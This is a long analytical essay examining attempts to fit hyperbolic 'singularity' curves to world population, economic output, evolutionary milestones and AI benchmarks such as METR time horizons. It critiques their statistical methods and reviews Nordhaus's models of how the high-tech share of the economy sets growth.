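Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth was already slowing, but did not think this counted against their forecast. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical infinity, because friction and finite size round off the approach to it. Growth peaked about 80 years before their predicted singularity, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so they took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime. This is reasonable physics, but it makes the date very hard to test, because faster growth could be read as support for the hyperbola and slower growth as support for the transition. The new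 regimes they considered possible range from a severe recession to the colonisation of other planets.

### Fitting the milestones of evolution

Besides population, the pace of history can be measured by how quickly major turning points follow one another. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* contains charts of this kind, which he describes as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, shows that one of them is a hyperbola with a pole.

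The data behind that chart come from Theodore Modis, who listed 27 milestones from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Korotayev turned each gap between milestones into a rate. If 125 years pass before the next milestone, for example, the rate is 1/125 per year. He then fitted a hyperbola:

rate = C / (t₀ − t)

The best fit had C = 2.05 and a pole at 2029. He did the same with 20 turning points chosen by the physicist Alexander Panov, which begin with the origin of life and end with the collapse of the communist bloc. That fit gave C = 1.89 and a pole at 2027. Both curves explain about 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

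That figure says very little about the date. A milestone two million years ago is about two million years from 2004 and about two million years from 2029, so it cannot help to choose between them. Only the most recent gaps can. Modis's last four, together with the fitted value of C, each imply a pole of their own:

| Gap between milestones | Length | Implied pole |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 314 years | 2106 |
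| Industrial revolution to modern physics and the car | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modern physics and the car to DNA and the transistor | 50 years | 2003 |
| DNA and the transistor to the Internet | 45 years | 2042 |

The date of 2029 is a compromise among these and depends on decisions such as counting modern physics, radio and the aeroplane as one milestone in 1900.

The way people choose milestones could also produce the curve by itself. We know more about recent events and divide them more finely. Suppose someone lists turning points so that each lies about half as far from the present as the one before. The gaps then shrink exactly as the equation requires with C = 2, and the pole falls at the time of writing, whatever the true pace of evolution was. Korotayev has many complaints about how Modis and Panov selected and dated their events, but he took the pattern seriously because the two men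 worked independently, from entirely different sources, and produced lists that often disagree. This rules out copying, but the two could still share a habit of seeing more turning points in the recent past.

The date also depends on the method. Panov had analysed his own list with a different technique and found a pole in 2004, 23 years earlier than Korotayev found using the same list. Korotayev and his colleagues got 2005 from a similar analysis of world output.

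Korotayev reads the pole in the late 2020s as a sign of an inflexion point, after which the pace of change slows for a long time. He does not expect technology to explode then. Population stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, several decades before the pole, and he thinks technology and the economy have begun to slow in the same way. On this reading, the dates 2027 and 2029 point to a slowdown, roughly the opposite of what Kurzweil meant by 2045.

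### Adding random shocks

The pole at 2047 that Davidson reports comes from Roodman's work, which is the most careful of this kind. Roodman used gross world product, the total output of the world economy, because he thinks it indicates the capacity to innovate better than population does. His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he calls this an "outside view", a forecast from historical base rates. The usual inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population growth slows and more countries catch up with the richest.

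Earlier fits drew a smooth curve and treated any deviation from it as error. But a plague or a war affects later observations too, because it changes the starting point for the growth that follows. Roodman therefore built a model in which output grows faster as it gets larger and random shocks continually hit it, with lasting effects. He fitted the model to the historical series and ran it thousands of times.

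Of the twenty runs he plots from 10,000 BCE, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527 for runs starting in 10,000 BCE and 2047 for runs starting from the actual level of output in 2019. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion merely possible, but the fitted model gives a chance of only 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never happens.

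He gives the 2047 median a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, from 2031 to 2063. The range describes how precisely the data determine the median within this model. Neither the range nor the figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ accounts for the chance that the model's structure is wrong.

Roodman also tested the model's predictions for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data only, simulated forward, and checked where actual output fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, in no particular order. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four results since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model allows for, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

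The recent misses matter most for the date. On the smooth curve through his data, output is $500 trillion ten years before the pole and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it. These two points imply a growth rate of about 1.79 divided by the number of years left, which is 6.4% a year in 2019. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a continuous growth rate of 3.65% a year. If the feedback is just as strong but growth starts from this slower rate, the pole comes 49 years after 2019, in 2068, which is five years beyond the end of his 95% range.

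#### Why economic theory does not rule it out

Roodman shows that the hyperbola is a special case of standard models of economic growth, so it has a basis in theory as well as in the fit to the data. In those models, labour, capital, skills and technology together produce output, and people reinvest part of the output to obtain more of the inputs. In his example, each input starts at 1 unit and output is also 1. In the first round, all four inputs double. Twice as much labour, capital and skill doubles output, and technology twice as good doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment then adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output is multiplied by nine, to 36. A third round takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764.

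Economists avoided this result for decades by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, set outside the model, however rich the world becomes. The assumption fit the steady growth of industrial countries over the past century but didn't explain where technology comes from. Once output can fund better technology, steady growth is no longer guaranteed. Growth may instead explode, depending on how strongly each input feeds back into the others and whether extra output still produces more people or something that can do their work.

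Like Ord, Roodman thinks time lags would prevent output from reaching infinity. When he tried a version of the model in which the economy uses up natural resources, the explosion turned almost at once into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run path of the human economy is unstable and might lead to a spike, a plunge or some mixture of the two. He calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but suggests that this distinction has little practical value.

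### How much of the early data is real

Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, comes from multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income in 1990 dollars. Roodman admits in the technical paper that calling such figures observations stretches the truth. Johansen and Sornette note that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model too, so a smooth curve through them may partly reflect smoothness that historians put in.

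The 1960 curve implies a population of about 95 million at the start of the Christian era, but Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of about 300 million, rising to 600 million by around 1600. Applied to those two figures, the straight-line method gives a pole near the year 3200, more than 1,100 years after the one von Foerster thought Elizabeth I could have predicted to within 110 years. Applied to the next rise, from 600 million to 1 billion in 1804, the same method gives a pole around 2110.

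Roodman reasonably replies that historians have some real evidence, including ancient Chinese and Roman censuses. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so an estimate of population is also a fair estimate of output. The earliest figures also have little influence on the pole. When Johansen and Sornette dropped all data before 1500, their date hardly changed, whereas dropping everything after 1970 changed it considerably.

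These replies support the date better than the equation. The main evidence for hyperbolic growth is that one curve seems to fit thousands of years, but the data for most of those years are estimates. Population and output are also not independent tests. If early output is mostly population multiplied by a constant, the two curves will look alike until about 1800.

### A few exponential eras

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson instead described world output as a sequence of exponential eras, each with a steady doubling time. The economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering and about every 900 years after the spread of farming, and it has doubled about every 15 years since the industrial revolution. The first transition made growth about 250 times as fast, and the second about 60 times. In this account, growth accelerates only at the transitions, and there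 is no pole.

The data do not clearly favour either reading. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson also plotted output against the time remaining until 2050 on logarithmic scales and found a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbola would give, with bumps at the transitions. Roodman's three high results for the nineteenth century support Hanson, since they suggest that the industrial revolution was a real break. Roodman's low results since 1990 also fit an era of steady growth.

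In Hanson's projection, if another transition is as large as one of the first two, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, assumed instead that the jumps are shrinking. The second was about a quarter of the first, so the third might be a quarter of the second, or about 15-fold. The economy would then double every year, which is still well above the 20% or 30% annual growth that economists use to define a singularity.

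Even the two observed jumps are not firmly established. The size of the second depends on the doubling time assigned to the industrial era. According to Johansen and Sornette, each era in Hanson's original analysis grew more than 100 times as fast as the one before, which implies an industrial doubling time of nine years or less. Roodman's series gives 19 years for the latest doubling. The table keeps the farming economy's doubling time at 900 years and the first jump at 250-fold.

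| Industrial doubling time | Size of second jump | Next doubling time, if the jump is 250-fold | If it equals the second jump | If it shrinks as Hall assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 100-fold | 13 days | 33 days | 2.7 months |
| 15 years | 60-fold | 22 days | 3 months | 1 year |
| 19 years | 47-fold | 28 days | 5 months | 2.1 years |

Hall's pattern of shrinkage cannot be checked against the past, because there have been only two jumps and any two numbers fit some pattern perfectly. Treating the jumps as random does not help much. If all jumps come from a single lognormal distribution, so that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard formula for predicting one more value from two observations gives an 80% forecast interval from about 3-fold to about 5,500-fold. Within that interval, the next doubling time could be anything from five and a half years to one day. A 95%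 interval is so wide that it includes growth slowing down more than ten-thousandfold.

The size of a jump determines how fast the next era grows but not when it begins, so a forecaster who wants a date must also assume something about how long eras last. In Hanson's paper, each era enlarged the world economy a few hundredfold before the next one took over. Output in Roodman's series grew 99-fold between 1820 and 2019. If the industrial era ends once output has grown 200-fold to 500-fold since 1820, and output doubles every 15 to 19 years until then, the next era begins between 2034 and 2063. Starting the count after output had doubled from its 1820 level would make all of these dates 15 to 19 years later.

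## Fitting a pole to measures of AI progress

World population and output change so slowly that it can take decades to show that a pole fitted to them is wrong. Measures of AI progress change within months, and several people have fitted hyperbolas to them in search of a nearer date. These series cover only a few years, so the date depends heavily on which curve the forecaster fits and how they measure its errors.

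### A Tuesday in July 2034

Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, calculated a pole to the millisecond and added a countdown clock. The blog post is half a joke, but the method is a real one. Pedersen collected five series:

1. scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
2. tokens per dollar, or how much text a dollar buys from an AI model
3. the gaps between releases of leading models
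4. the number of papers in the previous twelve months about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI models without anyone having planned them
5. the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot

He rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a hyperbola to it:

y = k / (t₀ − t) + c

Here t₀ is the pole, and k and c set the curve's scale and height. Once t₀ is fixed, ordinary straight-line regression gives the best k and c. Pedersen therefore tried a long grid of possible dates, fitted k and c for each, and recorded R², the share of the variation the curve explains. The best pole is the date at which R² peaks.

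When he added up the errors from all five series, the best date was always the last one on the grid, however far he extended it. For a hyperbola of this form, the wait until the pole is

wait = 2 × slope / (rate at which the slope is increasing)

If a series rises by 100 a year and its slope increases by 25 a year, the fitted hyperbola has a pole 8 years away. If the slope increases by only 10 a year, the pole is 20 years away. If the slope is constant, the series is a straight line and the pole is infinitely far away.

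Pedersen then looked at each series separately and used only those with a peak to set the date. Only the count of papers about emergent behaviour had one, and it fell on a Tuesday in July 2034.

The other four had no finite pole, for different reasons. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were already at around 90%, so that series was flattening. Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar because the values span five orders of magnitude. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so taking logarithms would remove the curvature even if the price halved every year. Copilot's share had only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable constants can pass through any two points wherever its pole is. A straight line fitted the release gaps best.

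Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. His choice of scales made the finding of a constant rate almost unavoidable. Scores on a capped test cannot rise without limit, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, not a constant rate.

The peak in the paper count is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exponential produces a peak too. If a series grows at a continuous rate g, its slope also grows at the rate g, and the formula above gives a pole 2/g years away. For steady growth of 28% a year (g = 0.25), the formula gives a pole eight years away, and a year later it still gives a pole eight years away. Pedersen's test compares the hyperbola only with a straight line. He had rejected exponentials at the start because they never reach infinity.

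Soon after publication, a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. For example, Pedersen had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet the score of a different model. He corrected all three, by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. MMLU had no peak, so its scores had never influenced the date, and the unchanged result is not evidence that the method is robust.

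### The interval from profile likelihood

Pedersen's 95% confidence interval comes from a method called profile likelihood. The likelihood of a curve is how probable the observed data would be if the curve were right and the data scattered randomly around it. For each possible date of the pole, the analyst finds the k and c that fit best and records the likelihood. The profile is the graph of these likelihoods against the date. The estimate is the date with the highest likelihood, and the interval contains every date at which the fit is not significantly worse.

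With independent, normally distributed errors, a date belongs in the interval if

S ≤ S_min × [1 + F / (n − 3)]

where S is the sum of squared errors with the pole at that date, S_min is the smallest such sum for any date, n is the number of data points, and 3 is the number of constants in the curve. F comes from a standard statistical table. With 20 data points F is 4.45, so the interval contains all dates for which S is within 26% of its minimum. With 8 data points F is 6.61, and S can be as much as 2.3 times its minimum.

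Unlike a plus-or-minus figure, this interval can be lopsided, as intervals for a pole usually should be. It can also have no latest date. A straight line corresponds to a pole at infinity, so if the line's errors are below the threshold, the data rule out no date after the estimate. In *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025), a constant counts as identifiable in practice only if its profile has a single highest point and its interval is finite. Four of Pedersen's series fail this test.

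A profile also shows when more than one date fits the data well. Johansen and Sornette's wavy curve for world population had one good fit with a pole in 2056 and another with a pole in 2079, which would appear as separate peaks in the profile. Sornette later co-wrote *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016), which applies a refined version of the method to a similar equation for financial bubbles. The refinement greatly reduced the number of false peaks and gave an interval for the date of the crash, where earlier work had given only a single date.

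The interval depends on the hyperbola being right, and it is not adjusted for Pedersen having chosen his series after seeing which of the five had a peak. Each value in the paper count also covers twelve months, so values less than a year apart include some of the same papers. Their errors are therefore not independent, which makes the calculated interval too narrow.

### A pole in METR's time horizons

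In 2025 a LessWrong user fitted a hyperbola to METR's 50% time horizons. The equation was

H = C / (t₀ − t)^q

where H is the time horizon and a larger q makes the approach to the pole more gradual. He published a pole for each of five values of q. The last column shows how long before the pole the horizon would reach one month of work.

| q | Pole | From a one-month horizon to the pole |
|---|---|---|
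| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 4 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The first three dates have now passed without time horizons becoming infinite. The first date was never plausible by Ord's argument about the length of each round of improvement, because companies were releasing new models months apart.

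Each extra unit of q moves the pole about six and a half months later. The growth rate of H is q divided by the time left before the pole, so the time left is q/g, where g is the present growth rate. Horizons were doubling about every four and a half months, which makes 1/g about six and a half months. The data determine g fairly well but constrain q only weakly, and the date depends on both.

The fit favoured later dates. Its error kept falling until q reached 40, and since each unit of q moves the pole six and a half months later, that puts the pole in the late 2040s. The user considered only values up to 3 realistic, because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and because he thought the pole should come within a few months after the horizon reached one month. His latest realistic date, 15 November 2026, therefore came from the limit he chose, not from the fit. That date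 is two days from the pole in the 1960 population fit.

#### Raw values or logarithms

The hyperbola seemed to fit much better than an exponential, but another LessWrong user found an error in the code. The code fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two fits on the raw values.

Suppose a curve is 20% too low both for GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, and for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 320 minutes. On a logarithmic scale the two errors are equal. In raw values they are 0.7 minutes and 64 minutes, and once squared, the second counts more than 8,000 times as much as the first. The latest models therefore almost entirely determine a curve fitted to raw values, while fitting to logarithms gives all models equal weight. The exponential came out worse because it had been fitted on one scale and judged on the other.

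The critic refitted both curves each way and measured the total squared error on raw values:

| Curve | Fitted to raw values | Fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola (q = 2 for raw values) | 0.141 | 6.9 |

The exponential had the smaller error in both columns. A longer write-up by the critic gives the hyperbola's error as 0.209 rather than 0.141, which does not change the order. The first user acknowledged the mistake and corrected his post.

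This removes the evidence for a pole without proving that growth is exponential. The critic also tried a double exponential, which predicts much faster growth and had almost the same error. An S-shaped curve, which predicts much slower growth, had a lower error, as expected given its extra adjustable constant.

### Why early data cannot locate a bend

An S-curve such as the logistic grows fastest at its inflexion point, at half its ceiling. Growth slows after that point, but forecasters get very little warning of it from the curve. The table compares a logistic curve with the exponential it initially follows, assuming the exponential doubles every four months.

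| Time before the inflexion point | Gap below the exponential |
|---|---|
| 20 months | 3% |
| 12 months | 11% |
| 8 months | 20% |
| 4 months | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

METR's estimates for the best models are so uncertain that a gap of 20% or even 33% is undetectable. A ceiling ten times higher would move the bend by more than a year but barely change the early part of the curve. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* notes that the forecaster has to estimate the strength of a damping term that may not be visible in the early data.

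Biologists meet the same difficulty even when they know the equation is suitable. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) applied profile likelihood to the first five days of a simulated growth experiment and identified the growth rate but not the maximum size. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that data reaching the middle of a logistic curve still left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

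#### Modis's milestones

Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to Theodore Modis's list of milestones, but Modis has argued since 2002 that the list follows an S-curve. Modis assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the years until the next one. The sooner the next milestone follows, therefore, the more complexity a milestone adds. He then fits a curve to the complexity, counting time in milestones rather than years.

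Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that a logistic and an exponential curve fit the data about equally well, except at the latest point, where the exponential is too high. The two curves give very different forecasts.

| Milestones still to come | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
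| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential column, each gap is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many further milestones would arrive before the end of 2021. A curve that is exponential in the number of milestones is hyperbolic in calendar time. Modis saw none of the five milestones the exponential had predicted and took this as support for the logistic.

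The logistic forecast was not much more accurate than the exponential one. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, which the logistic had predicted ten years too late and the exponential fourteen years too early. He refitted the logistic to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and now expects the next one between 2050 and 2052, with longer gaps after that.

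In the older fit, the peak of complexity coincided with the latest milestone, in the 1990s. In the new fit, it falls just before the latest milestone, which is now AI. Because the peak has moved later with the data, the new fit is weak evidence that it has arrived. Modis acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential, so the last few milestones determine the bend. As with Korotayev's fit, the date also depends on which events count as milestones.

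#### An inflexion point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found an inflexion point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the LessWrong one. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, while Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic to raw values and measured both errors on them. They acknowledge that this is unfair and say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

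The simple logistic soon failed. The exponential that the LessWrong critic fitted to raw values gave a time horizon of about 1.6 hours on 6 June 2025. If the logistic was near that level at its inflexion point, its ceiling would be twice that value, or a little over 3 hours. The ceiling would be about 5 hours if METR's later change of tasks raised all horizons by 55%, as it did GPT-5's. By May 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was at least 16 hours.

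Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training of models to work through a problem in steps. The basic curve bends in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, each bending later than the last, keeps growing rapidly until the final bend. Past exponential growth could therefore soon give way to a plateau, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so earlier data could not distinguish them. Reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November update are evidence against the model.

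#### Whether "it will level off" is a forecast

Scott Alexander replied to arguments of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that anyone who uses this to deny that AI will reach a particular level has to say when the curve will bend and why it will bend before that level. Forecasters have often expected a bend too soon. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters wrongly expected the growth of solar power to level off. Alexander ranks the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues first among such mistakes because the next model released was far above it.

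Alexander recommends Lindy's law to people who do not claim to understand what drives a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a process will last about as much longer as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, the median forecast in 2026 is that it will continue for seven more years. In the simplest version of the rule, the chance that a trend of age A ends within the next x years is x / (A + x), which gives 2/9, or 22%, for the next two years.

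The rule's estimate depends on the start date. Alexander describes the rule as using the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. Counting from 2024 gives a median of two more years at the present pace. The next change could be an acceleration as easily as a slowdown, so the rule does not particularly support expecting a plateau. Alexander's main objection, that a predicted bend without a date cannot be compared with a forecast that has one, still holds.

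### Three checks on a fitted date

Dropping one series at a time shows which ones determine the date. When Pedersen dropped the count of papers, his date jumped to the end of the search grid, but dropping any of the other four series did not change it. If all five contributed to the date, dropping any one of them should have shifted it a little.

The second check is to change the measure. A forecaster can refit every curve to raw values and then to logarithms, as the LessWrong critic did, and can also change the quantity being measured. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a value of about 840,000 years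 for Claude Opus 4.5, which falls to 35.9 minutes if skilled people with better incentives would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

The new measure is very unstable because it depends on where two success curves cross, one for people and one for the AI model. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves the crossing far, and once they no longer cross, the horizon is infinite. A measure like this can therefore have a pole even while AI improves at a steady pace.

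The third check is to compare curves on data they were not fitted to. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth to METR's results and scored each on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, one at a time. The scores were almost equal, but the dates were not:

| Growth in time horizons | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
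| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The same analysis also fitted a curve with a pole. The Bayesian method required a starting range of plausible dates for the pole, and METR's data hardly changed that range. The data contained almost no information about when a pole would occur or whether there was one.

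Leaving out scattered results mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps. A forecast has to extend beyond the data, so holding back the latest models is a harder test. The LessWrong curves from 2025 allow this test because their data ended with GPT-5. The table extends them to February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The last column adds the same 55% for METR's new tasks.

| Curve fitted in 2025 | Forecast horizon | Adjusted for the new tasks |
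|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 21 hours | 32 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | None (pole already past) | None |

METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Six months of new data had ruled out only the hyperbola whose pole had already passed. The other three curves were still inside the interval, although one would become infinite in three months, another would in nine months, and the third never would.

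## How the high-tech share sets the growth rate

The curves fitted so far each follow a single quantity, such as world output or METR's time horizon, but an economy is a mixture of sectors that improve at very different speeds. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, while overall US business productivity has grown by little more than 1% a year. How much the fast sectors add to overall growth depends on the high-tech share, which is the fraction of output, spending or capital in fast-improving information technology.

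Take an economy with two sectors, which Nordhaus labels information and handicrafts. If the total amount of work stays the same, the economy's growth is the average of the two sectors' productivity growth, weighted by their shares of spending:

growth = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares, which add up to 1, and h₁ and h₂ are the rates of productivity growth. Suppose information improves by 10% a year and handicrafts do not improve at all. The economy grows by 0.2% a year if people spend 2% of their money on information, by 5% if they spend half, and by 10% if they spend all of it. Growth therefore speeds up only as the fast sector's share rises. An economy cannot grow faster than its fastest sector, so this economy would never reach the 20% growth that Nordhaus calls a singularity.

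### Baumol's effect

From the 1960s the economist William Baumol argued that slow sectors tend to take a growing share of spending. As information gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but if the increase doesn't make up for the lower price, its share of their spending falls. Handicrafts then come to dominate spending, and growth falls towards the handicraft rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus calls the opposite case, in which the fast sector comes to dominate, "Baumol's cost euphoria".

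Which of the two happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to a good that becomes cheaper. The price of information relative to handicrafts falls at the rate h₁ − h₂. In response, the quantity of information that people buy relative to handicrafts rises at σ(h₁ − h₂). Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of the two spending shares changes each year at

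σ(h₁ − h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

This assumes that σ stays constant and that people do not favour either good as they get richer.

For the share of information to rise from 2% to 50%, the ratio has to rise from 2/98 to 1, a factor of 49. The natural logarithm of 49 is 3.89. With a 10-point gap in productivity growth and σ = 1.25, the ratio grows by 2.5% a year, and the rise takes 3.89 / 0.025 = 156 years.

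| σ | Years until information is half of spending | Years until it is half of output at fixed prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never (share falls) | 78 |
| 1 | Never (share stays at 2%) | 39 |
| 1.1 | 390 | 35 |
| 1.25 | 156 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 26 |
| 2 | 39 | 19 |

The predicted date is most sensitive to the elasticity σ when σ is only slightly above 1. Economists could hardly tell an elasticity of 1.1 from one of 1.25, but the difference moves the predicted date by more than 230 years.

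#### Shares at fixed prices

The last column of the table values every year's output in the same economies at first-year prices. This leaves out the fall in the price of information, so the ratio grows at σ times the gap. With σ = 1.25, it grows 12.5% a year instead of 2.5%, and the wait shrinks from 156 years to 31. In year 31, information makes up half of output at first-year prices but only about 4% of spending, and it adds 0.4 percentage points to growth.

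With σ = 0.5, the two measures move in opposite directions. Over 78 years the fixed-price share rises from 2% to 50%, while the spending share falls from 2% to 0.04%. The growth formula uses current spending shares, so a forecaster who puts fixed-price shares into it will expect acceleration much too soon, or expect it in an economy that is slowing down. Baumol and two colleagues made a related mistake in a 1985 paper. Nordhaus notes that they used old-style output indexes, which biased their calculations of real output shares.

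### When information capital produces more of itself

Nordhaus's second model removes the limit on growth by making information something that producers use as well as something that people buy. Output comes from labour and information capital, and people invest a fixed fraction of it in more information capital. A better computer then helps to produce more computers. Growth is

growth = α(h + k) + (1 − α)n

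where α is capital's share of income, h is the rate at which capital improves in quality, k is the growth of the capital stock, and n is the growth of the labour force.

The elasticity σ now measures how easily producers can replace labour with capital, and the model has three outcomes:

- If σ is below 1, capital's share falls towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as the labour force.
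- If σ is exactly 1, capital's share stays constant and so does growth. With α at one third, h at 10% and a constant labour force, the economy grows by 5% a year.
- If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100% and growth accelerates without limit.

In the third case, output eventually becomes proportional to the capital stock multiplied by its quality. Suppose that at that stage quality improves by 10% a year and investment adds 10% a year to the stock, so output grows by 20% a year. Ten years later, each unit of capital produces 2.7 times as much, so the same rate of saving adds 27% a year to the stock and output grows by 37% a year. Growth reaches 84% after another ten years and 211% ten years after that.

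Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The growth rate rises exponentially, so output grows as a double exponential but stays finite at every date. To get a singularity date from the model, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as 20% growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ = 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth crosses 20% when capital's share of income is about 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages rise too, by 200% a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income is shrinking towards zero. The 70 years start from the simulation's year zero, which does not correspond to any calendar year, so a forecaster who wants a date must work out how far along this path the real economy is.

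### Evidence on the elasticity

Nordhaus tested which way consumer spending moves using US data on 89 categories of consumption from 1929 onward. He regressed the change in each category's spending on the change in its relative price. Under the two-sector formula, spending changes by (1 − σ) times the change in price, so subtracting his coefficient from 1 gives an estimate of σ.

| Period | Coefficient | Implied σ |
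|---|---|---|
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| All sub-periods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Over the whole period, people spent a smaller share of their money on goods that became relatively cheaper, as Baumol expected. Only the latest subperiod has an implied elasticity above 1, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.38. With a 10-point productivity gap, the high-tech share would grow from 2% to 50% in about 100 years if the elasticity were at the top of that interval, but would never reach 50% if it were at the bottom.

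These are averages over all kinds of goods, and information technology could be different. Nordhaus found that an elasticity of 1.25 almost exactly matched the rise in the share of computers after 2000. But other information technology did not consistently fit this pattern. Prices of video equipment fell by 11% a year, yet its share of spending also fell. The Internet's share of spending rose by 25% a year while its relative price fell by only 5%, which would imply an elasticity of about 5.6. A more likely explanation is that many households were going online for the first time, and the formula does not allow for new products.

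Evidence from producers points more clearly to an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also calculate the share of US private business income that goes to computers as capital. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Consumers, by contrast, devoted a larger share of their spending to computers after 2000, so a forecaster could expect acceleration or stagnation depending on which share they used.

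### If AI can do the work of people

All these estimates come from a period when most machines needed people to operate them. Davidson gives the example of distributing more and more laptops around the world. They make workers more productive at first, but once everyone has one, nobody is left to use the extra laptops. AI that could also do the worker's job would remove this limit. In many of the growth models he reviewed, growth above 30% a year depends crucially on AI raising the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1.

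He argues that such AI would restore the feedback loop that drove hyperbolic growth in the past, until richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output could again pay for extra workers, this time AI systems.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how strong the loop has to be. In their model, output is

Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including those that do the work of people. If doubling all the machines doubles output, β is 1. Research improves A, but ideas get harder to find as A rises. Using an estimate for the US economy, they assume that 1% more research effort eventually raises technology by only 0.32%.

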